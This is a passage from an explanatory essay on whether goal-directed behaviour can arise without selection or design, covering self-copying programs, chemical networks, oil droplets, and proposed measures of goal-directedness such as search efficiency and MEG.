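For example, suppose *k*₁ is 2, the other three constants are 1, and the network starts with 10 units of *a* and 20 of *b*. Each minute, the network makes 20 units of *x* and destroys 10 times the amount of *x* present, so *x* settles at 2. If someone adds *x* until there are 4 units, the network destroys 40 a minute while still making 20, and *x* falls back to 2. If someone removes half of the *a* and *b*, production drops to 10 and destruction to 5 times *x*, so *x* still settles at 2.

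The network therefore has a goal in the cybernetic sense, at least in the equations, which leave out the raw material that real chemistry would need to make *x*. On the organisational account, the level of *x* isn't the network's own goal, because *a* and *b* would continue equally well without *x*.

Self-maintenance can also be very fragile. In another of their networks, *a* makes more of itself with the help of a catalyst *c*, and also breaks down. Its amount changes at a rate of (*k*₁ × *c* − *k*₂) × *a*. Slightly too much *c* makes *a* grow without limit, and slightly too little makes it disappear. Busseniers and colleagues think this is a problem for theories in which life began with autocatalytic sets, groups of chemicals that speed up one another's production. Such a set tends to grow until it has used up its food. They accept that a dependable outside supply could prevent this, and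 some places on the early Earth may have provided one.

### How often would this happen?

CLEA reports that organisations appeared spontaneously in its simulated reaction networks once the networks were large and complex enough, but it doesn't yet know how large they have to be. An organisation also need not be stable. *Chemical Organization Theory as a General Modeling Framework for Self-Sustaining Systems* (Heylighen, Beigi and Veloz, 2024) describes organisations as attractors, but *Synergy and Complementarity* (2026) points out that an organisation may not contain an attractor at a given set of reaction rates, and that several attractors may share the same substances. Mathematically, however, the substances present in any steady state must form an organisation.

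This affects how widely the word "goal" applies. *Goals as Emergent Autopoietic Processes* treats every organisation as having a basic form of emergent goal. CLEA is stricter, requiring an organisation to recover from a wide range of disturbances. It excludes convection cells, the loops of rising and sinking liquid in a heated pan, because a small drop in the temperature difference across the liquid may destroy them.

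The stricter definition is better, but it makes the origin of goals harder to explain, since most organisations that form by chance are probably fragile. CLEA hypothesises that repeated disturbances knock networks out of small basins until they land in a large one and stay there. This would be a sort of selection without copying. Justin Garson, who thinks functions can come from differences in how long things last, might even count it as selection proper. CLEA has not yet simulated the process in detail, so for now it is a reasonable idea about how chemistry could have acquired goals, rather than evidence that it did.

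### Programs that copy themselves

Copying has more experimental support, though the experiments were run on computers. Some earlier simulations, such as Thomas Ray's Tierra, began with a self-copying program that a person had written. The simulations in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with random characters instead.

1. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random characters. Only 10 of the 256 possible characters are instructions. These move two pointers, add or subtract one, repeat a loop, or copy a character from one pointer's position to the other's.
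2. In each round, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end and ran the result as a single program. Either half could overwrite itself or the other half.
3. After at most 8,192 steps, the computer cut the result in two and put both halves back. It also changed a few characters at random.

The computer did not score programs or reward copying, but self-copying programs still took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. The researchers detected this by compressing the soup, because a file full of copies compresses much better than a file of random characters. In one typical copier, a loop copied a character into the neighbouring program, moved the pointers and repeated. The copy came out backwards, but the copier was a palindrome, so the copy matched the original.

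They then varied the conditions to find out where the copiers came from.

| Condition | Runs in which copiers took over |
|---|---|
| 16,000 rounds, with random changes | About 40% |
| 16,000 rounds, no random changes, fixed schedule of pairings | About 50% |
| 128 rounds | 0.3% |
| 128 rounds, starting with one hand-written copier | 22% |

The random changes were clearly not necessary. The third row suggests that few runs began with a copier, though it may miss some because a copier can be destroyed before it spreads. If a copier takes over about a fifth of the time, as in the last row, then 3 successes in 1,000 runs imply that perhaps 14 began with one. That is still far fewer than the 400 in which copiers eventually took over. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and one another.

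Whether self-copying programs arise depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of the language Forth, a single character can copy itself, and copiers took over nearly every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest copier the researchers could write was 60 characters long, and none appeared in billions of executions. None appeared in a variant that allows a copier of 25 characters either. When the researchers added a working copier to either version, it often took over. Copiers therefore arose from random beginnings, but under rules that people had chosen and that made copying easy.

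### Was the interaction necessary?

In July 2026 some of the same researchers corrected part of this account. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a detector that finds individual copiers before they spread. It runs a program against random partners, runs the offspring the same way for several generations, and checks whether later generations still match. This let them compare interaction against generating programs at random and testing each one.

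| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Programs that interact in a soup | 5 million |
| Random, every character equally likely | 29 million |
| Random, with each character as common as it is among those that interacting programs write shortly before copiers take over | 1.7 million |
| Random, with instructions making up about half the characters | 450,000 |
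| The same, with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The number 64 helps because it can set the two pointers exactly one program apart, so that a copy lands in the right place. With this adjustment, random generation needed about 53 times fewer programs than interaction did. (Knierim and colleagues put the factor at roughly 25, apparently because they counted interactions, each of which produces two programs to test.)

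Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find copiers. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza had already found some by random search among Lisp programs. But the fastest searches in the table relied on information about which characters are instructions and how far apart the pointers should be, which wouldn't be available in a natural soup. Without any of this information, random generation was about six times slower than interaction.

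Copiers still need interaction to spread, since a program can't overwrite another without interacting with it. Knierim and colleagues also cancelled interactions that built long strings out of fragments from earlier copying. Copiers still appeared, but they didn't take over. The first copier apparently doesn't need a long history of gradual assembly.

### A route without evolution, or the start of it?

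The first copier in a soup has no ancestors that copied themselves, so selection for copying can't explain it. Selection starts almost immediately once copies exist. When the researchers used the instructions of a real processor, the Z80, one family of copiers spread first, and another with a more robust method of copying later replaced it. These programs varied, passed on their differences and spread at different rates, which is all that natural selection requires. In Forth, it is less clear which copiers arose before selection began, because copiers of whole programs built on the one-character copier, so selection had probably already helped produce them.

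The experiment is best described as the start of evolution rather than an alternative to it. It shows that selection can begin without a designer writing the first copier, which is a substantial result about the origin of life. It shows less about goals, because the copier is open-loop, meaning that it writes the same characters whatever it encounters and never checks the copy. If an experimenter altered a character that does nothing, the copier's descendants would carry the alteration indefinitely, because the copier has no standard to correct it against.

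The soup as a whole does correct some errors, since working copiers overwrite broken ones. Heylighen could call a soup full of copiers an attractor. But this process preserves whatever copies best, and that changes over time. On the selected-effects account, the first copier's loop has no function, but its descendants' loops do, because they exist as a result of earlier copying. Goals could then evolve in these programs, as they did in organisms, but selection would have produced them.

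### Networks of genes that learn

Levin writes that very simple systems of interacting chemicals "learn and make inferences" when researchers check. Part of the evidence comes from computer models of gene regulatory networks, in which the products of some genes raise or lower the activity of others. His group has tested whether such models can acquire memories, including the kind Ivan Pavlov studied in dogs, which learned to salivate at a signal that regularly came before food.

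A made-up circuit shows how genes could do this. Signal A, which stands for the food, switches on gene R. Signal B, the sound, has no effect on R at first. Another gene, M, comes on only when both signals arrive together, and then keeps itself on. While M is on, B alone can switch on R, so one pairing is enough to train the circuit. The circuit's connections stay the same, because the memory consists of M's move between two stable states, which Heylighen calls attractors.

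Memory like this might arise in any sufficiently complex network, or selection might have built it into living cells. To test this, *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, from Levin's group, compares biological networks with 500 random ones. The researchers gave each random network 10 genes, the average size of the biological networks they had surveyed. They matched the two groups on the number of connections, how many ran into and out of each gene, and several measures of how central each gene was. Among other things, they then compared how often each type of memory occurred in the two groups.

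They concluded that biological networks have "unique memory profiles". This is evidence that selection shaped the memory of gene networks, and against the idea that any similar network would have the same kind of memory. It isn't conclusive, because the comparison networks can't match the biological ones in every feature. Biologists also tend to model pathways that already interest them, such as switches and clocks, which may be unusually good at storing information.

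Despite the difference, simple memory can probably arise without selection. The circuit above needs only a handful of connections, so some random networks will contain one like it by chance. Selection probably then made simple memory more common or more useful.

Even so, the circuit doesn't pursue a goal. R comes on after signal B whether or not that has any good effect, and nothing in the network responds to what happens next. In Pavlovian learning generally, the learner's response doesn't determine whether the food arrives. A rat that learns to press a lever, by contrast, presses because of what pressing has brought it. To make a case for goals, researchers would need to let a network's response affect the signals it receives, and then see whether it learns responses that bring about a particular result.

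### Oil that follows a gradient

Some oil droplets can swim through water and follow chemical gradients, much as bacteria do, though they contain no cells, genes or electronics. The chemist Martin Hanczyc and his colleagues made droplets of nitrobenzene containing oleic anhydride, a substance that reacts with water, and placed them in strongly alkaline water. The reaction makes the surface tension uneven across the droplet. Liquid flows along the surface and circulates inside, which moves the droplet and brings fresh anhydride to the surface. The droplet keeps moving until the anhydride runs out.

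The droplet can follow differences in alkalinity because these affect the reaction on each side of it. Hanczyc argued that the surface acts as a sensor and the circulating liquid as a motor, giving the droplet a primitive link between sensing and movement. In 2010, István Lagzi and colleagues put droplets into a maze with a chemical attractant at the exit. The chemical spread through the maze, and the droplets took the shortest way out by following the steepest gradient.

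*What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* argues that such droplets don't model cognition itself, though the researchers who make them mostly don't claim that they do. It defines cognition as a link between sensing and movement that serves the system's needs. Sugar attracts a bacterium and feeds it, but the chemical at the end of the maze does nothing to maintain a droplet. The philosophers Leonardo Bich and Alvaro Moreno add that the outside gradient alone determines the droplet's direction, whereas a bacterium's movement comes from the same machinery that keeps it alive.

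This contrast is partly right, but it overstates how responsive bacteria usually are to their own needs. In 1969 Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* also swims towards some sugar-like substances that it can't use as food. In those cases, the chemistry outside steers the bacterium much as it steers the droplet. The bacterium does have an internal loop that adjusts its receptors, but the larger difference is that following gradients normally leads it to the food it needs to keep its machinery running.

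The droplets also have something like a memory. They leave waste that changes the water and makes them veer away from their own trail. Slime moulds similarly avoid the slime they left on ground they have already searched, but they stop avoiding it when no unexplored ground is left. *What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* takes this as a sign that a slime mould's use of its trail depends on its needs, while a droplet cannot ignore its own.

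Matthew Egbert, who has also built simulated robots with self-sustaining habits, takes a more generous view, suggesting that the system is the surface reaction, the flow and the movement, not the whole droplet. The reaction runs faster in more alkaline water, and the flow carries the droplet there, so the process seeks out the conditions that favour it. *What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* replies that any benefit to the droplet is accidental.

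A simpler difficulty is that a droplet carries its own fuel, so a faster reaction should use the fuel up sooner unless the water supplies more. Following the gradient might therefore make the process end earlier. Researchers could check by timing how long droplets keep moving with and without a gradient. If droplets that followed a gradient kept moving longer, Egbert's view would look much stronger.

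Whatever the answer, *What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* presents the droplets as useful counterexamples to the common assumption that behaviors such as finding the way through a maze require internal representations.

### Which of these is a goal?

Following a gradient has the best claim to being goal-directed. A droplet can reach the same place from different starting points, uses energy to get there, and should change course if someone moves the source of the attracting chemical. *E. coli*'s swimming counted as goal-directed in the cybernetic sense for the same reasons, so to be consistent, the droplet's movement should count too. The network that keeps *x* at 2 also qualifies, though only as a model. Copying and Pavlovian memory do not qualify by themselves, although evolution has used both extensively.

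The droplets' steering depends on surface tension and a reaction with water, and neither needs a chemist to keep it going. A defender of the causal claim can point out that the droplets were mixed by chemists, who are products of selection. But some oil drops probably followed gradients before there were laboratories, so the origin thesis seems right about goals in this thin sense.

The claim that goal-directed systems can arise from random beginnings is much less secure for goals that belong to a system itself. The droplet follows gradients but doesn't renew its fuel, and the chemical organisations renew their members but don't move. A droplet that made its fuel and surface from materials in the water, and moved towards those materials, could fail to maintain itself if it went the wrong way. If droplets like that formed in an ordinary mixture of chemicals, without earlier generations, a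 selectionist's only remaining objection would be the constitutive one, that behaviour without a history of selection doesn't count as having a goal.

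## How can anyone test whether a system has a goal?

The oldest test is to disturb the system and see whether it gets back on course, and to start it from different places and see whether it reaches the same end. Philosophers call these abilities persistence and plasticity. Gerd Sommerhoff used ideas of this kind to define goal-directedness in 1950, and Ernest Nagel developed them in the 1970s. One of Nagel's examples was the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90 per cent whether someone has just drunk a litre of water or sweated one out.

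### Persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, measure persistence by how much more often a thing moves towards the goal than it would by chance. They measure plasticity by how much longer its path becomes as it starts further from the goal, compared with a straight path. Reaching the goal is weak evidence on its own, because even something that wanders at random along a line will eventually reach any given point.

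Suppose a beetle moves along a line in one-centimetre steps, 80 per cent of them towards a crumb. Chance would give 50 per cent, so its persistence is 30 percentage points. It gets 0.6 centimetres closer with each step on average, so it needs about 1.7 steps for each centimetre between its starting point and the crumb, compared with one step for a beetle that never went the wrong way.

Lee and McShea tried their measures on *E. coli* in a chemical gradient and on a person following a heat gradient. They conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and that persistence and plasticity seem to be partly independent. But they don't offer a score above which a system counts as having a goal. Their measures compare systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and the observer has to specify the goal first.

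Persistence and plasticity are too broad a test of whether something has a goal. They would make death a dog's goal and reaching the ground a stone's goal, and nobody thinks either is true. A dog dies whatever it eats and wherever it lives, and if a vet cures it of one disease, it will die later of something else. A stone reaches the ground from any height, and if someone catches it and lets go, it falls again.

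Nagel could answer both examples, because he also required the parts of a system to compensate for changes in one another. The stone has no parts that do this. The dog's parts do, but mostly in ways that keep it alive, and it dies when they fail. Some living things have machinery for dying, such as body cells that take themselves apart when they are badly damaged. These cells and the dog both end up dead, but they differ in what their parts are doing.

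A marble in a bowl is harder to exclude, because it rolls back after a push. Okasha describes an extra condition, "orthogonality", that Nagel added for such cases, and finds it somewhat obscure. Roughly, whatever makes the correction must be able to vary independently of what it corrects. The force on the marble depends directly on how far up the side it is, so neither can change without the other. In a house with a thermostat, someone can disconnect the switch, so that the heating stays off even when the room is cold.

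But someone could also flatten the bowl, which would leave the marble off-centre with nothing to push it back. Nagel's condition therefore excludes the marble only if the shape of the bowl doesn't count as part of the system. Heylighen's requirement that a system use energy to stay at its goal excludes the marble more simply.

### Which goal is it?

Even when a system clearly has a goal, its behaviour usually fits several possible goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A tennis player who wins may have wanted only to win, or to win by a certain margin. One can always describe a goal more finely, and the finer description will often fit the same behaviour.

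Some goals can't affect behaviour through feedback, because they don't exist. Lee and McShea mention the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of people who search for the Holy Grail. No signal from the Grail corrects their route. Okasha gives the example of a salmon whose home stream has dried up. The salmon can't reach the stream, but its journey still seems to have been aimed there.

Experimenters can rule out some candidates. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two tests for an animal that has learned to get food by pressing a lever. In one, the experimenter makes the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness, and checks whether the animal still presses. If it does, the pressing is just a habit. In the other, the experimenter makes the food depend on a different action and checks whether the animal learns this. Dickinson argues that rats pass both tests. Okasha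 thinks the second is too strict, because an animal could act on something like a desire without being able to work out what causes what.

These tests can show that a rat's goal is the food rather than the pressing, but not whether its goal is the taste or the calories. Further experiments could settle that, but would leave even finer questions open. Okasha concludes that it is better to look for a state inside the system that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour.

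Looking inside a system can correct a mistaken impression. *Portia* spiders take detours to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and they seem to study the ground before setting out. Okasha reports experiments which showed that the spider chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule about the horizontal lines in its field of vision, rather than planning a route. The spider still has the goal of reaching its prey in the cybernetic sense, but it doesn't need to represent the route.

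But if having a goal required an inner representation of it, many of the standard examples would not count, including *E. coli*, which climbs a gradient without representing the top. Okasha accepts that his proposal may pick out the wrong cases. If it does, he says, people should conclude that "goal-directed" doesn't name a single natural kind. People tend from childhood to see purposes where there are none, and he suggests that this tendency may be all that unites a tadpole's development, a firefly's display and an immune response.

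### Prediction and the intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that doesn't require finding a hidden state. An observer treats the system as if it had beliefs and desires, works out what it should do given those, and checks whether this helps predict what it does. Dennett called this the intentional stance. For example, someone playing against a chess program can often predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win, without knowing anything about its code.

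This test works well for the dog and the stone. Assuming that the dog wants to die gives bad predictions, because a dog that wanted to die would presumably stop eating or lie down in the road. Assuming that the stone wants to reach the ground gives a correct prediction, but the law of gravity gives the same one and also lets us calculate when the stone will land.

The answer depends on what else the observer knows, though. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek could have predicted more about bacteria by assuming that they wanted food. A modern biologist who knows the chemistry of the receptors gains little or nothing from that assumption, even though the bacteria are the same. Okasha notes that Dennett drew no sharp line between having a goal and behaving as if one had it, so Dennett could accept this result. Whether a useful description is enough for real agency is a separate question.

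### Ranking systems by how to change them

Levin's version of the test is about control as well as prediction. It uses the continuum from his Oxford talk, which *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* calls an "axis of persuadability".

| Example | What changes its behaviour best | What the experimenter needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clock | Rebuilding or rewiring it | How its parts work |
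| Thermostat | Resetting its set point | How to read and change the set point, but not how the system reaches it |
| Animal | Training it | What it finds rewarding, but not how it stores what it learns |
| Human being | Giving a reasoned argument | Which reasons the person will understand and accept |

The further down the table a system is, the less the experimenter needs to know about its mechanism, because the system handles more of the task itself. Levin thinks people can credit a system with too much cognition or too little. Someone who credits a thermostat with hopes and dreams will not control it any better, and someone who tries to change a dog's habits by rewiring its brain will never finish.

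The axis is useful for choosing an experiment, but a system's place on it depends on which behaviour the experimenter wants to change. An argument may be the best way to change a person's vote, but a drug is a better way to lower her blood pressure. Levin wants to weigh the prediction and control each approach gives against the effort and knowledge it takes, and expressing that comparison as a number would require common units for all four.

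A small signal can also have a large effect without persuading anything. A four-digit code, for example, opens a safe that would otherwise take hours to drill. Levin excludes such cases by distinguishing being moved by an argument from being triggered by a signal. But to apply this distinction, a tester has to find out whether the system has understood something, which is at least as hard as finding out whether it has a goal.

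### Better than blind search

Chis-Ciure and Levin offer an actual number. They first describe the problem as a set of possible states, the moves between them and what each move costs, the moves that are physically impossible, a way of evaluating states, and how far ahead the system can look. They then compare the system with a blind searcher that chooses at random among the same possible moves. Search efficiency is

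*K* = log₁₀(average cost of blind search ÷ average cost for the system)

A system that does no better than chance has a *K* of 0. Each extra unit means that it is ten times more efficient.

For example, imagine a line of 100 steps with a wall at one end and food at the other. A blind walker starts at the wall and steps left or right with equal probability, except at the wall, where it can only step towards the food. When it is *k* steps from the wall, it needs an average of 100² − *k*² more steps to reach the food. (Each step fits this formula because the average of its values at the two neighbouring positions is exactly one less than its value at the current position.) At the start *k* is 0, so the walk takes 10,000 steps on average. A walker that always steps towards the food takes 100, so its *K* is log₁₀(10,000/100), or 2. The beetle that goes the right way 80 per cent of the time would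 take about 166 steps, so its *K* is about 1.8.

Chis-Ciure and Levin calculate *K* for the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which crawls towards a chemical called cyclic AMP, over a distance of 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. Using measurements of how the cells wander with nothing to follow, they estimate that a blind search would take between 15,000 and 20,000 seconds. They say the amoeba takes about 100 seconds in a gradient, so *K* is about 2.2 or 2.3. That would mean crawling at 60 micrometres a minute, but these cells typically manage around 10, which would lower *K* to about 1.5. The amoeba would still do far better than chance.

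Chis-Ciure and Levin's other example is planarian worms that regrew their heads in barium. About 2,700 gene transcripts differed in activity in the new heads. They suppose a worm needed to change the right ten of these.

1. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten out of 2,700.
2. A worm fragment has about 100,000 stem cells. If each tried a new combination every 30 hours, they would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds to try them all, which is vastly longer than the age of the universe.
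3. The worms took 37 days, or 3.2 million seconds.
4. The ratio is about 10²¹, so *K* is about 21.

They call this estimate conservative because the real problem probably involves more than ten genes. But they also assume that only one combination works, which may make blind search look much slower than it is. If one combination in a billion worked, 100,000 cells would find one in about 34 years on average, and *K* would be about 2.5. If one in a million worked, blind search would take less than two weeks and be faster than the worm. Nobody knows how many combinations would work, so the figure of 21 is very weak evidence of how much better the worm does than blind search.

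*K* also can't distinguish a good search from a stored answer. Planarian cells that already had a response to overexcitation would get a very high *K* in barium without searching for anything. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that *K* is only as good as the blind search used for comparison. They consider it an advantage that researchers have to state their assumptions. This does let critics recalculate the result.

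### Why a stone scores well

If the line were tilted so that the food was at the bottom of a slope, a stone put in the beetle's place would roll straight down in 100 steps. Its *K* would be 2, as high as a perfect walker's.

Chis-Ciure and Levin could reply that the blind searcher must face the same physical limits as the system. A stone can't roll uphill by itself, so a blind searcher with the stone's limits would also go straight down, and *K* would be 0. This is the right answer for the stone, but a sceptic could argue in the same way that if the amoeba's receptors and the chemistry behind them count as physical limits, a blind searcher with those limits would also crawl up the gradient. Anyone calculating *K* must therefore first decide which influences belong to the agent and which to its surroundings.

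Nagel's idea about independent parts can be used to test whether a system has a goal. If an experimenter removes an amoeba's receptors for cyclic AMP, the cell still crawls but no longer follows the chemical's gradient. The amoeba therefore needs the receptors to follow the gradient, but not to move. A stone has no part that an experimenter could remove to make it roll in random directions instead of downhill.

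Chis-Ciure and Levin follow William James in defining intelligence as reaching the same end by different means, but a single value of *K* doesn't show whether a system can do this. Researchers could also measure *K* again after moving the food or putting a ridge in the way. The stone would roll to the bottom wherever the food was, and a small hollow would stop it for good. A stream of water would fill the hollow and spill over the edge, so getting past an obstacle isn't enough to show that a system has a goal. A good test would also look for machinery that makes the correction and that an experimenter can switch off.

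### A mouse and some cheese

Computer scientists have measured goal-directedness in a way that follows Dennett more closely. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. A system's choices have a high MEG for a goal if assuming that it pursues that goal predicts the choices much better than random guessing does. The measure is meant to help monitor how goal-directed AI systems are, because many of the harms that people fear from AI involve the pursuit of goals.

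Their example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, which is equally likely to be the left or the right. The mouse can tell which, and it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. A mouse that wanted the cheese but sometimes made mistakes would go the right way with probability

e^β/(e^β + e^−β)

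where β says how reliably it acts on what it wants. If β is 0 the mouse chooses at random, and if β is very large it almost never goes wrong. This is the most random behaviour that achieves a given level of success, so it assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and its competence.

1. The value of β that best fits this mouse is log 2, or about 0.69, which makes the predicted probability exactly 0.8.
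2. The average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actual choice is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. (These are natural logarithms.)
3. Random guessing gives each choice a probability of a half, and log 0.5 is −0.69.
4. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two options, and so would a mouse that always ran away from it. MacDermott and colleagues explain that MEG measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident, and a mouse that never reaches the cheese is clearly not choosing at random. They say it would be easy to give such a mouse a negative score instead.

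They also tested MEG in a simulated grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one side and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. As they made the agent choose at random more often, its MEG fell towards zero. When they made the goal easier by enlarging the target area, the MEG of an agent that behaved perfectly also fell, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded.

If the observer doesn't know the goal, a computer can search for the one that gives the highest maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). This search can also find a more exact goal than the one an observer had in mind. In one test, the highest MEG it found stayed high when researchers enlarged the target area. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so the goal of reaching just those squares explained its behaviour better than the goal the researchers had set.

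But it doesn't remove the underdetermination. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later one. So an agent working towards a state next week will look at least as goal-directed towards some state tomorrow. They see this as an advantage, because observers don't have to wait long for evidence. But the system may therefore score highest on a means to its goal rather than on the goal itself.

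The choice of what to measure matters even more. If the observer allows any goal that concerns the system's own movements, every system that behaves in a fixed way gets the maximum score just for doing what it always does. A clock, for example, would be perfectly directed at ticking. But a system will seem aimless if the observer doesn't think to measure whatever its goal concerns.

### Is the measure objective?

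Rajcic and Søgaard test MEG with some awkward cases. In one, the mouse is in a maze with no cheese. Nothing it does can get it any, so its MEG for cheese is zero whether it searches every corner or wanders about. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. Someone could say that the mouse can't affect the outcome, or that it chooses between routes to the same outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard think the verdict depends on how one sets up the model.

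The maze without cheese raises the same problem as the salmon's dried-up stream. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that a score of zero means only that the mouse's choices there give no evidence of the goal, and that an experimenter could get some by putting the cheese back. This is a good reply, but it implies that MEG measures what an observer can learn from a particular situation, so the same mouse will score differently in another.

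Testing for a goal is harder when other agents are involved. If two mice are after the same cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. The second claim seems right, but the first doesn't follow from it. Speed also depends on the frame of reference, yet two people who use the same frame will get the same answer. Similarly, once an observer has stated the goal, the options and the comparison, anyone can check the score. The harder problem is that there is often no good reason to choose one goal, set of options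 and comparison over another.

Researchers have tried to improve on scores like MEG with two other methods. Tom Everitt, who helped develop MEG, has since worked with other colleagues on a way to separate willingness from ability. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, the researchers measure what a system can do, work out the best result it could get with those abilities, and compare that with the result it actually gets. A weak climber who tries as hard as he can should score higher than a strong one who gives up halfway.

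Xu and Rivera look inside artificial neural networks instead. They trained some networks with frequent feedback and others with rare feedback, assuming that rare feedback produces goal-directed networks. They then trained a second program to tell the two kinds apart from their internal activity. This avoids having to define a goal, but if rare feedback doesn't always produce goals, the program will have learned to detect something else.

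### How far ahead does it look?

A further proposal, based on the free energy principle, grades systems by how far ahead their internal models predict. A cup of tea cools towards room temperature at a rate that depends only on how hot the tea and the room are now. A person adds cold milk to the tea because she expects to burn her tongue otherwise. She compares what would happen with and without the milk, and she may take a small sip first to find out how hot the tea is. On this proposal, only systems that can compare possible futures are full agents. Evolution is not one, because selection acts on the organisms that exist now.

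This gives a clear reason to treat the stone and the tea differently from the person. It also suggests a way to check how far ahead the goals in Levin's cognitive light cones lie.

Foresight is hard to see in behaviour, however. Young squirrels bury nuts before they have ever seen a winter, so burying nuts in autumn doesn't show that a squirrel is planning for one. Natural selection probably produced a habit that shorter days or plentiful nuts can trigger. An experimenter could test whether a squirrel expects anything from burying nuts by always removing them and seeing whether it stops. Foresight is much easier to measure in some machines. A programmer can read from a chess program's code how many moves ahead it looks, and by this standard it would rank far above a bacterium.

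### What the tests leave to the observer

All of these tests depend on choices by the person who uses them, but the choices differ.

| Test | Who picks the goal? | What does the observer compare the system with? | How does a stone on a slope do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence and plasticity | The observer | Random movement and a direct path | Well |
| Intentional stance | The observer, who keeps the one that predicts best | The best other explanation the observer has | Badly, if the observer knows some physics |
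| Persuadability | The observer, who picks a behaviour to change | Other ways of changing it | At the bottom |
| Search efficiency | The observer | Blind search | Well, unless the slope counts as a limit on the search |
| MEG | The observer, or a computer searching among goals the observer allows | Random choice | Well, if its direction counts as a choice |
| Predictive depth | The observer, as part of a model of the system | Models that look less far ahead | Badly |

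The numerical measures compare a system with chance, which is a weak baseline. Critics such as DiFrisco and Gawne attribute wound healing to a known mechanism with feedback, not to chance, and a high *K* or MEG is no evidence against that explanation. Dennett's test and Levin's axis allow a comparison with the mechanism, but they don't produce a number that two laboratories could compare.

None of these tests takes a system's origin into account, so a copy of *E. coli* assembled by chemists would score the same as a natural one. The tests therefore can't help with the constitutive claim, but researchers can use them to investigate the causal claim by looking for goal-directed behaviour in things that nobody designed or selected.

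Origin can still affect which goal an observer decides to test. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that the way a living thing evaluates states will often stand for fitness, such as reproductive success. A biologist who knows how squirrels evolved has a reason to test whether burying nuts helps them survive the winter, even if squirrels don't think about winter when they do it. Xu and Rivera's method also relies partly on origin, because they labelled their example networks by how they had trained them. An oil droplet that follows a gradient has no history of selection or training to suggest what its goal might be. The experimenter has to guess a goal, move the source of the gradient, and find out which part of the droplet makes it turn.

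## If agency is this widespread, does the word still mean anything?

Bacteria, thermostats and oil droplets all count as goal-directed in the cybernetic sense. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and the bioethicist David Resnik define an agent as a system with the capacity to promote its goals, and say it need not be conscious or even alive. Their examples include viruses, computer programs, robots and corporations. Many critics think a word this broad no longer means much, though for different reasons.

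### Agents that need not have minds

The best-known defence of the broad usage is *Cognition All the Way Down*, a 2020 essay by Levin and Daniel Dennett. They argued that engineers had been building mechanisms with goals since the 1940s without any mysticism, and suggested, in a line that Bourrat and Barron quote, that "biologists catch up". In a passage that Ball quotes, they wrote that agents "need not be conscious, need not understand, need not have minds". In their view, an agent does need a structure that lets it use information to perform tasks, the most basic of which is to preserve itself.

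Dennett had argued since the 1970s that a clever agent can consist of less clever ones. A chess player's mind might have one part that lists the legal moves and another that compares them. Each of those parts consists of simpler parts, until the jobs are so simple that a switch could do them and no unexplained mind remains. Levin and Dennett thought of bodies in a similar way, with cells as some of the simpler agents.

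Levin and Resnik's definition is broader than the one in the 2020 essay. They count a home thermostat as an agent, although it does nothing to preserve itself. But they limit their claim in three ways. They say researchers should use mental terms only where experiments show the terms are useful. They also say the approach doesn't depend on any one set of experiments or on bioelectricity, and that every goal-directed system has a physical mechanism, which "will never be magic". They still want to talk about goals because, they say, knowing the genes and proteins in tissues like those of frogs and flatworms was not enough to reveal what the tissues could do.

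### A word that applies to everything

If everything is an agent, calling a cell an agent doesn't distinguish it from a stone. Defenders reply that agency comes in degrees and kinds. Everything has a temperature too, and temperature is still a useful concept because things differ in it. In Philip Ball's Quanta Magazine essay *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell says he doesn't think it helps to divide the world strictly into agents and non-agents.

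This reply is right in principle, but it needs a scale. Temperature is useful partly because different thermometers give the same reading, whereas existing measures of goal-directedness give different results even for a stone on a slope. Mitchell's colleague Henry Potter told Quanta Magazine that the main way to make agency a scientific concept would be to develop measurable indicators for its different dimensions. He is probably right, but that work is still at an early stage.

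When people ask Levin whether the weather has intentions on his view, he answers that somebody should try training it. A researcher could start with a smaller system, such as an upright ring of tubing filled with water. Heating the bottom and cooling the top makes the water circulate in one direction or the other, and at some levels of heating it reverses at irregular intervals. The researcher could add a short pulse of heat whenever the water was moving clockwise, and give a second ring the same pulses at random times. If only the first ring came to circulate clockwise more of the time, and continued to do so long after the pulses stopped and the extra heat had gone, that would be evidence of learning.

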